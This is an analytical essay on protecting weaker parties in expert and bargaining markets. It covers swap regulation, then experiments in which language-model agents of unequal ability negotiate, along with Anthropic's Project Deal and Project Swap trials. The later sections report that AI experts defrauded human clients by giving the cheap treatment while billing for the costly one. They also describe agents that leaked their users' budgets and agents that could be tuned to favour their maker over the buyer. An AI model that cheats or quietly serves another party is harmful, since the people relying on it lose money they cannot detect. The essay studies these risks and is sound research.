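Britain's financial regulator then secured compensation that the courts would not award. From 2012 it had the banks review swaps they had sold to smaller and less sophisticated businesses. In a pilot review of 173 sales, more than 90% had broken at least one rule, and the banks eventually paid about £2.2 billion. This is good evidence that holding banks liable can get money back for clients who would never have sued, or would have lost if they had.

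Outside the laboratory, the evidence that liability keeps experts honest in the first place is weaker. Liability did so in experiments, but Erlei notes that real expert markets enforce it imperfectly. Ille won its case six years after signing its swap, and a taxi passenger who never learns of a detour won't bring a claim.

### An independent representative

Under the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and rules that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted in 2012, a dealer that offers a swap to a state, city or public pension plan must have good reason to believe that the client has a qualified independent representative. The representative must understand the swap, act in the client's best interests, and assess whether the price is fair and the swap appropriate. The representative must not have worked for the dealer in the past year or been recommended by the dealer.

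The client then has to judge an adviser instead of a swap, which is often easier because an adviser who works for many towns builds up a record that the towns can compare. But the dealer can usually rely on a written statement that the adviser qualifies as the town's representative, so a town that chooses badly may get little protection. An adviser whose fee depends on the deal going through also has a reason to approve it, even if he has no connection with the dealer.

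The case for the rule is mostly legal and economic reasoning, and the tests with dentists and computer repairers bear on it only indirectly. In those tests, mentioning another expert didn't make the first one more honest, but the clients still had to decide by themselves whether to accept the work. A representative who estimates what the swap is worth and can advise the town to refuse it does much more than a mention of another expert.

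### Banning complicated forms

If clients can't judge a product and won't hire anyone who can, a government can forbid its sale. Célérier and Vallée report that Norway banned the sale of structured products to ordinary investors in 2008. In 2010 France allowed no more than three features in structured products that put the buyer's capital at risk, and in 2011 Belgium asked banks to voluntarily stop selling particularly complicated structured products. Italy suspended new derivatives for local governments in 2008 and later made the ban permanent, with narrow exceptions. In England, the House of Lords ruled in 1991, in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham*, that local councils had no legal power to enter into swaps.

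Banning a product protects people who read and understand nothing about it, which disclosure can't do. But a ban also blocks useful deals, such as a plain swap that fixes a town's interest payments. The link between complexity and markups supports limiting complexity, but it doesn't show that a ban leaves buyers better off, since they may move their money into something just as expensive.

The effect of a rule on complex products also depends on which products it covers. By Célérier and Vallée's count, at least three quarters of the products in their data had three features or fewer, so a limit like the French one would allow most of them, including Fixeo, which has exactly three. European rules of 2007 required sellers to test whether complex products suited their customers, but most structured products escaped the tests because banks sold them in a type of fund that the rules classed as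 "non-complex".

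## Simulated negotiations between AI models of unequal ability

The experts in the credence-goods experiments knew more than their clients but were no cleverer. Researchers can vary ability by using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have one model, acting as a buyer's agent, bargain in writing with another acting as a seller's agent, and repeat this thousands of times with different pairs of models.

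### What a weaker agent costs its user

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Five models came from OpenAI, ranging from the old GPT-3.5 to o3; two came from DeepSeek; and two came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's had a budget.

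Zhu and colleagues classed DeepSeek-R1 as strong and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak, because DeepSeek-R1 consistently got better results. They then compared 39 deals that every pairing of these models had completed.

When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. The weak models got 3.0% to 5.1% off when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and paid about 1% to 2% more in total. As sellers, they gave DeepSeek-R1 11% to 17% off, and took in about 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did.

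This last figure is a fall in price, although the paper calls it a loss of profit. The effect on profit can be much larger. Suppose a dealer paid $18,000 for a car that would normally sell for $20,000. A price 14% lower is $17,200, which turns a profit of $2,000 into a loss of $800. The average payment in these 39 deals was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the totals.

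The choice of seller model affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the buyer moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. One possible reason is that buyers didn't know the wholesale cost, so even a capable buyer couldn't tell how low the seller could go.

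In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured how agents divided the surplus from a trade. They gave each seller a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum, so they could calculate each side's share. Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. In 400 listings, a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal.

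| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. The most lopsided split came when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3 and got 11.6% of the surplus. If a farmer values a machine at 100 and it costs a workshop 60 to supply, a buyer's share of 11.6% means he pays about 95. If o3 had bargained for both sides, he would have got 32.3% of the surplus and paid about 87. The weaker agent would therefore cost him about 8, and he could not tell this from the price alone.

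As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller to close the deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, closing about two-thirds of the gap between its last bid and its limit in each round. With a limit of 100 and a bid of 70, it would typically bid 90 next, while o3 would bid 84. Despite conceding faster, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 86% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, compared with 98% for o3.

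Bergemann and colleagues ranked the models by the surplus they won and had no separate measure of ability. So the tournament shows how much the choice of agent matters, but not whether a generally more intelligent model bargains better. A habit such as opening high may explain much of o3's lead.

Weaker models can learn such habits. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 reversed the drop in deals but also some of the gain in surplus. In a different set of negotiations, *PieArena* (2026) found that scaffolding, software that guides a model through a task, helped weaker models substantially and the leading models only modestly. A user may therefore be able to close part of the gap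 without buying a better model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, did measure ability separately, using each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. More than 30 models played over 5,000 games, in which they divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to pay for shared projects.

A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), describes an index of exploitation that compares what each agent gets with a fair share. For items and treaties, the fair share comes from Nash's rule of maximising the product of the two sides' gains. For shared projects, it comes from Lindahl cost sharing, where each side pays in proportion to how much it values the project. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to one agent and 40 to the other, the first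 should pay 40 and the second 20.

Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of ability of the leading models at the time. A weaker party can therefore end up worse off when the other side's agent improves, even if the total gain grows. For example, if the total gain grows from 40 to 50 but the farmer's share falls from a half to a third, he gets about 17 instead of 20.

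The conference listing of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater ability didn't always bring better results when the agents' interests conflicted strongly. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help either. LMArena ratings are an imperfect measure of bargaining ability, because people may vote for a model that writes clearly and gives in too easily.

A model's average result depends on which opponents it met. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game and look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where nobody would gain by switching. This is closer to a real user's position, because the best choice of agent may depend on what everyone else is using.

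### Where ability stops predicting the split

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that ability predicted the size of the surplus well, but who got it much less well. In their game, a supplier makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop resells it for $60. The two bargain over the quantity and the total payment. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40.

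They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, and defined ability by a model's place in its maker's range:

| Place in the range | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max |

The flagship models here are newer than any in the tournament or the consumer study, but OpenAI and Google have since replaced them with later generations too.

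When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the flagships achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and the baseline models 91.0%. The buyer's average share was 61% for flagships, 53% for mid-tier models and 46% for baseline models, so greater ability didn't bring the split closer to even. The buyer's share also varied widely among the flagships, from 38% with GPT-5.2 to 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. The better models' results did vary less from one negotiation to the next.

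These figures come from models bargaining with copies of themselves, so they don't measure the effect of a gap in ability. To measure that effect, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. The next table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52% | 42% |

The more capable model did better both as seller and as buyer. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. More capable agents also did better in Project Deal, a trial in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees.

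The results differ from those of the other studies when models from different companies negotiate. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other two flagships, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a company's bargaining style can outweigh the ability of its models. But all the models in this test were flagships, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one company's best model meets another's worst. Zhu and colleagues tested models from different companies with wide gaps in ability, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5, and the stronger model clearly won.

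What each side knows probably matters as well. Liang and Xu's instructions gave both agents the production cost, the resale price and the odds of high demand, so each could estimate what the other stood to gain. In the tournament, neither side knew the other's limits, so a skilled bargainer had more to find out and more to hide.

The supply-chain game also penalizes delay, by an amount that depends on each agent's patience figure. At 0.9, a deal lost a tenth of its value to that agent with every extra round, and at 0.4 it lost 60%. In theory, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the surplus, but the models gave such buyers 40%. When the buyer was patient and the seller very impatient, the buyer should have got 91% but got 71%. The splits were closer to even than theory predicts, which softened the effect of a poor bargaining position, but a poor position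 is different from a lack of ability.

Patience still affected the split more than ability did. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini played each other and themselves, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to about 67% depending on patience, while swapping the models' roles changed it by about 17 points. Users write their agents' instructions, so they can choose what level of patience to state. Some buyers' agents even earned more when their instructions understated the user's patience. But the experiment's instructions presented the other side's patience level to each agent as fact, whereas a real opponent has no reason to believe a buyer who claims to be patient.

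### Loss-making contracts and automatic profit checks

Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. The flagship models always complied when they bargained with their own copies, and the mid-tier models failed in 0.6% of agreements. With baseline models, one side lost money in 19.2% of agreements. GPT-4o-mini accounted for most of these, with a rate of 36.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B with 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model designed to reason step by step before answering, had a rate of 2.9%.

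In one case, a shop with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and noted privately that this left a small profit. At $60 each, the shop would only break even if it sold all 40. Demand averaged 40 units but would be lower half the time, so the shop could expect to sell only about 36, for revenue of about $2,161 and an expected loss of $239. In another case, a supplier asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make, and told the buyer that this price covered its costs.

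A short program can prevent such errors by calculating the expected profit from every contract and refusing to sign if the result is negative. Liang and Xu recommend this for weak models. They identified the bad contracts with the same calculation, so the check would have caught them all. The check tests whether a party is at least as well off as with no deal, using only that party's own figures. The user doesn't have to understand the other side's agent or trust its arguments.

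The figures given to the program have to be right. Suppose the supplier persuades the shop that average demand is 50 units instead of 40. The program would calculate that the shop will sell about 39 of its 40 units and bring in about $2,350. It would approve a payment of $2,300, but the shop would actually lose about $139. So the forecast has to come from the shop's own records or from someone with no stake in the sale.

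Agents can also fail at much simpler checks. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and even o3 in 2.7%. GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable, at 0.4%, although it did worst in the supply-chain game. It probably did better with budgets because keeping to one only requires comparing two numbers, while estimating profit under uncertain demand requires a calculation that it often gets wrong.

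Some agents keep to their limits until they meet a stronger opponent. In the 200 tournament listings where no deal could benefit both sides, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. No other buyer averaged more than 0.4%. When o3 bargained with itself, the seller never sold below its minimum. A company that tests its agent only against a copy of itself, or against ordinary opponents, could miss this weakness. A profit check would block these sales whoever the opponent was, because persuasion does not affect the program.

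The same check does not stop the farmer's agent from accepting a small share of the surplus. It would let the agent pay 95, or even 99, for a machine worth 100 to the farmer. The farmer could set the limit at 85, which guarantees him a gain of at least 15 from any deal. But if the workshop's cost were 90, he would miss a purchase that could have benefited them both.

Zhu and colleagues found another reason to give an agent a low limit. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points larger with the tightest budgets than with the loosest, and agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget. Some of that difference arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can't complete a deal without a discount. Still, a buyer with plenty of money should probably not tell his agent how much he has.

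### Restricting what agents can say

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers' agents revealed the buyer's budget to the seller, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. If the budget was above the retail price, the seller sometimes raised its price to match, and the buyer paid more than the listed price. A form that accepted only a price would prevent this kind of leak.

Liang and Xu restricted agents in the supply-chain game to making numerical offers and accepting or rejecting them. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus that agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The average split hardly changed, but it shifted for some models. The buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini, while the split moved in the seller's favour with two of Google's models.

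So removing conversation doesn't remove a model's bargaining style, because much of that style lies in the numbers it proposes. It is still unclear whether removing conversation protects a weaker agent, because each model in this test bargained with a copy of itself. The tournament's results suggest that protection would be partial at best, since o3 could still open at three times cost by proposing only a price.

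In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents bargained over several issues at once. They often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but they didn't use this knowledge to trade one concession for another. Requiring each offer to state what the agent would give and what it wanted in return made the offers easier to read but no more effective. Readable offers may still help a user review a deal before signing, though the experiment didn't test that.

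### Protocols that software enforces

Software can also require agents to follow a fixed procedure. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* with two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In the basic version of their task, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent gains 2 points per unit of the first good and 1 per unit of the second, and the other gains the reverse. Splitting both goods evenly gives them 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of the good it prefers gives them 400.

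When agents that bargained freely reached agreement, they achieved about 75% of the possible total, which is what an even split produces in the basic version. When offers and replies had to follow a required format, agents that agreed achieved 76% with Llama 3.1 and 84% with Llama 4 Scout. The agreement rate rose from 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1 and from 93% to 100% for Llama 4 Scout.

The required format added about one agreement for Llama 3.1 and two for the other model. Each condition had only 30 negotiations, so these increases could easily be chance. Llama 3.1's increase had looked larger because the software missed two real agreements, which Albayaydh and Zhao found when they read the model's three recorded failures.

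They also tested a program that sat between the agents and sent back any message that broke the rules, for example by offering more of a good than existed. With this program, results varied less from one negotiation to the next, especially for Llama 3.1. The average result improved slightly for Llama 3.1 and not at all for Llama 4 Scout. Such a program would still pass a terrible offer that followed the rules, so a weaker party would also need a profit check.

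In a harder task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs among themselves, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that their design was partly to blame, but the result still suggests that a procedure can be too demanding for the agents that have to follow it.

### Do AI agents bid honestly when honesty is best?

A strategyproof procedure protects a participant only if that participant acts on its true preferences. Albayaydh and Zhao tested this with a sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Three copies of the same model valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. When Llama 4 Scout had the value of 90, it bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With the same value, Llama 3.1 bid 90 once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

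The right bidder won every time, so the winners alone would not have shown any difference between the models. The mistakes were harmless only because the nearest rival valued the item at 65. If that rival had valued it more, a bidder could have missed a gain by bidding 75 or taken a loss by bidding 100.

Human bidders make the same kind of mistake in sealed auctions and do much better in clock auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't run a clock auction, so their experiment can't show whether AI agents also benefit from the simpler format. If an agent knows the item's value, though, the user can easily avoid the mistake by having ordinary software, instead of the language model, submit that value as the bid. Strategyproof rules have this advantage over free bargaining, where no one-line program can haggle well.

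### Games and mediators that limit the stronger side

A stronger agent may have less room to exploit a weaker one in some kinds of negotiation than in others. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable under gaps in ability than dividing items or funding shared projects. The Princeton thesis, however, found the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and diplomatic accords, while in shared budgeting the agents mainly struggled to coordinate when money was scarce. These findings could both be true if exploitation in treaty games starts high and changes little as the gap widens. Without a clearer explanation, they give little reason to advise a less able party to prefer a treaty.

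A mediator could change the game more directly. In game theory, a mediator can be a program that makes a move on behalf of anyone who asks it to, according to a published rule. Agents that each serve their own user can reach outcomes that are bad for everyone, but *AI Mediators* (2025) draws on game theory to argue that this isn't inevitable.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can work, with the same points as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the other player if only one defects). The mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. If the other player uses the mediator, an agent gets 3 by using it too and at most 1 by playing alone. If the other player doesn't use it, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the agent's best move anyway. So using the mediator is never worse than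 playing alone, and the agent doesn't need to predict what a cleverer opponent will do.

A weak agent, or its user, can check this reasoning in a minute. They also need to know that the mediator will follow its rule, which is easier if they can inspect the program or someone they trust runs it. Dividing a surplus is harder to mediate than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it has no single obvious outcome like 3 points each. Someone has to write a rule for the split, and the mediator needs figures for what the deal is worth to each side. If the agents report those figures themselves, a stronger agent may find a way to profit from misreporting.

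## Trials in which people depend on AI agents or AI experts

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded the belongings of real people, not invented clients as in those simulations. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, gave each $100 to spend, and had its Claude models do all the buying and selling for them.

### One market, run four times

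Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack. Their owners couldn't step in or approve a deal.

The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and in it the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after they had answered a survey about all four. They then exchanged goods according to the real run. Because that run used only Opus, nobody lost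 money through Haiku.

The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
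| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In the real run, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Someone who made as many of each through Haiku would have been about $14 worse off, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make.

Opus got $3.64 more than Haiku on average for the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs with a different model selling each time. Some gaps were much wider, though any one of them could be luck. The same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked $40 for it and accepted $35. The price estimates may be a little high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may also have found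 keener buyers.

### Whether the owners could have noticed

In the survey, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the write-up leaves out which party each end of the scale stood for. If the ends stood for buyer and seller, the average could have hidden Haiku's losses even if people saw them clearly. Suppose Haiku sells ten items too cheaply and buys ten others for too much. If people rate the first ten 5, as unfair to the seller, and the other ten 3, as unfair to the buyer, the average is 4, the same as for twenty fair deals.

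An owner looking at one deal had little chance of seeing the loss anyway. The bicycle's owner could check that the $38 her agent got for the broken bike was more than it was worth to her. But to see that she had missed out on another $27, she would have to know what a better agent would have got from the same buyer, and outside an experiment she could not have a second agent sell the same bicycle to find out.

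The survey did let people make that comparison, by showing them the results of all four runs and asking them to rank the runs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher. Tossing coins would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But the sample is too small to show that people couldn't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, and even if two-thirds of all users preferred it, a sample of this size would fall short of that threshold more than half the time. Each ranking also took in everything a person had bought and sold in a run, so someone might sensibly prefer the run in which they overpaid for something they loved.

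Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a 7-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this. Customers' willingness to pay may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent bargains.

Telling the agent to bargain hard didn't help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers.

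All the participants were volunteers from the company that built both models. They probably knew more about AI models than most people, which should have made a weak agent easier to spot. The market was also friendly, because they were trading used goods with colleagues. A professional dealer with money at stake might exploit Haiku much more thoroughly than a colleague's agent did, but the trial can't show how much. Only 61 of the 69 participants began the survey, and 52 finished it.

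### What an agent knows about its client

One participant came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) looked at this problem more closely. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

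Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where random guessing would average 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still an unreliable basis for trading, because if the books on offer were like the ones people ranked, an agent that swapped whenever it expected an improvement would leave its client with a worse book about four times in ten.

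The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But they found that the trading itself went well, and that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their clients.

How well an agent knows its client's preferences is one of the few things about it that a less capable client is well placed to check. Before letting the agent trade for her, she could ask it to predict her choices between things she knows well, then count its mistakes. She doesn't need to understand bargaining to do this, because she knows her own preferences best. The test doesn't measure whether the agent can get a good price.

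### Human clients and AI experts

An AI agent is supposed to work for the person who depends on it, but an AI expert may work for the other side. Erlei tested the second case with the credence-goods game, in which clients can't tell whether they need the large treatment or the small one. Human clients chose among four experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now several generations old. The clients knew that each expert was an AI earning money for a human owner. The AI had instructions to maximise its owner's payoff.

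The table compares these markets with ones in which people played the experts. A client who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

| | Client's average income, human experts | Client's average income, AI experts | Expert's average income, human experts | Expert's average income, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Verifiability | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Liability | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

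Under every rule, clients did worse with AI experts while the experts' owners did better. Without liability, clients would have done better not to take part. Owners therefore have a reason to switch to AI even where it reduces the combined gains of both sides.

Fraud explains much of the difference. Only about 30% of the human experts planned to cheat even one of their four clients. With no rules, the AI gave every client the small treatment and billed for the large one. Clients seem to have half expected this, since 66% of them traded with human experts and only 44% with AI ones.

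In another version, the AI also saw the choices that 300 human clients had made in the earlier markets. With no rules, it raised its higher price from 5 to 7, and about as many clients came as before. Their average payoff was now slightly below zero. The AI had learned something from the human data about what clients would put up with, and clients didn't become more cautious when the price rose.

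Under verifiability, the same data led the AI to post equal markups, with prices of 4 and 8 and a profit of 2 on either treatment. Two-thirds of clients trusted it, as many as trusted human experts. It then gave them all the small treatment. A client who had checked the markups and expected honesty would have expected an average gain of 4, but she got 1. Equal markups failed to ensure honest treatment here, as they had among students, even though the AI gained nothing by being dishonest.

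Liability removed the difference in trust between human and AI experts, with about 78% of clients trading in both cases. The AI gave the large treatment to everyone who needed it, but it charged 8, when competition should have pushed the price down to 5. All four experts were copies of one model and set the same prices, so clients gained nothing by shopping around. When the model was given data from 300 simulated markets between AIs, it charged 6, and clients earned 3.4 on average. Liability therefore guaranteed the cure, but the clients' share of the surplus depended on what data the model had.

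AI clients avoided experts far more than human clients did. In markets where the same model played both sides, no client approached an expert unless the experts were liable, in which case every client did. Avoiding experts protected clients from fraud, but it also kept them from experts who would have treated them honestly.

### Disclosing an AI's instructions

In Erlei's last experiment, human experts could treat clients themselves or let the AI set the prices and choose the treatments, and most used the AI. In some versions, the AI's objective was fixed as maximising the expert's payoff. In others, the expert chose among four prompts. The most popular were to maximise the expert's own payoff and to maximise the combined payoff of expert and client. About a fifth of experts chose a prompt to consider only fairness between the two.

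Clients always saw whether an expert had handed over to the AI. Some of them also saw its objective. These are the results with no other rules in force:

| AI's objective | Share of possible income achieved | Client's average income | Expert's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, disclosed | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish, disclosed | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
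| Always selfish, hidden | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose, disclosure helped clients find the honest ones. The share of clients who picked a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who picked one that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Experts who did the work themselves also lost clients, because nobody could see their objectives. Under liability, where clients were already sure of a cure, disclosure made no significant difference.

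Experts earned the most in the last row, where every AI was selfish and clients didn't know it. So where no other rule protects clients, some experts will want to hide or misstate their AI's objective.

In the experiment, the experts couldn't misrepresent the AI's prompt, because the researchers showed clients the real one. The experts also didn't know that clients would see it. A real garage would write its own disclosure, so it could put up a sign saying that its assistant maximises the joint benefit of garage and customer, then run a different prompt. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be needed for such statements to be more than "cheap talk".

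A prompt is short and easy to read, so it should be easier to check than a mechanic's thoughts. The company that hosts the model could confirm which prompt a garage is using. The client would have to trust the host, but one host serves many garages, so an auditor could check the host on behalf of all their clients.

Even with a confirmed prompt, the client still has to predict what the AI will do with it. In the markets between AIs, the model told to care only about fairness still undertreated half of the time under verifiability. The model told to maximise the combined payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability. It was following its instructions, since overcharging moves money from the client to the expert and leaves the total unchanged, but a client who reads "joint benefit" in the prompt may well not expect to be overcharged.

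### Lending the weaker side a helper

A client who faces a stronger party could bring her own AI, and current models negotiate well enough to make that worthwhile. *PieArena*, the 2026 study that tested scaffolding, also had a leading model negotiate against Yale MBA students who had studied negotiation for a semester. The model did at least as well as the students.

Project Deal provides the closest evidence on what happens when the weaker side gets a better helper. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. The items differed between the two groups, so the $2.45 that buyers saved on identical items by using Opus instead of Haiku is a more reliable estimate of how much a better agent reduces the buyer's loss.

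Those owners had to leave everything to their agents. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with a helper they can ignore. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help available from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

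| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Suggests a move that the player can edit | Comments on a move the player has drafted | Makes the move itself |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

The remaining players wanted no AI. The last row compares each game with groups in an earlier experiment who played without AI and achieved 54% of the possible gain.

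People liked the adviser best, but only the delegate seemed to make them much better off. The evidence for this benefit is suggestive at most. Chance alone would produce a benefit this large about 3% of the time if it were the only comparison, but about 10% of the time after correcting for the three comparisons made. The groups without AI also came from a different experiment, although Zhu, Thain and colleagues recruited and paid people the same way in both.

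Trades that began with the adviser's suggestions produced a joint gain about 20% larger than trades that players in the same games proposed by themselves. But players asked for a suggestion only about half the time, and they changed 29% of the suggestions they used, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Players who had decided to accept or refuse an offer kept to their decision 96% of the time after hearing from the coach.

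The researchers call this a human filter. Some of it may come from the set-up. Players had 60 seconds per turn, the model used about ten of them, and nobody had told the players that the AI was better at the game than people. One player who rejected all help wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". That was reasonable without evidence of the AI's ability, but it probably cost the player money.

In the delegate games, players who never used the AI for a proposal gained about a fifth more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the players who did use it. Their higher gains could be due to chance, or better players may have been more inclined to rely on themselves. Well-chosen trades could also produce large gains in this game, so players had less reason to fight over a fixed amount. Everyone in a group had the same kind of help available, so the experiment doesn't show how someone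 without an agent would fare against an opponent with a capable one.

### Why trust in the helper matters

A player who overrides a good adviser loses money, but overriding is her only protection against a bad one. The chip traders' adviser was designed to serve their interests, so filtering its advice could only hurt them. A real client doesn't know whether her adviser is good or bad, and if she could reliably judge its advice, she would need it much less.

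Relying on a helper therefore gives her new things to check. She can test whether it knows what she wants, as the book traders could have done. She can't judge its bargaining ability from any one deal, but she can from the results of hundreds of deals by many users, if someone collects and publishes them.

It is harder to establish whether an agent is loyal to its user. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and make money from agents, and how a firm makes its money will affect whom its agents serve. Suppose the maker of a shopping agent gets 5% of every sale from the seller. If the agent bargains a $1,000 laptop down to $900, it saves the buyer $100 and costs its maker $5. If it pushes too hard and the sale falls through, the maker loses $50. An agent tuned to earn the most for its maker would give in early, and to the buyer this would look like ordinary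 bargaining. She could avoid the problem by paying for the agent herself, either directly or with a share of measured savings, as long as the maker takes nothing from the seller.

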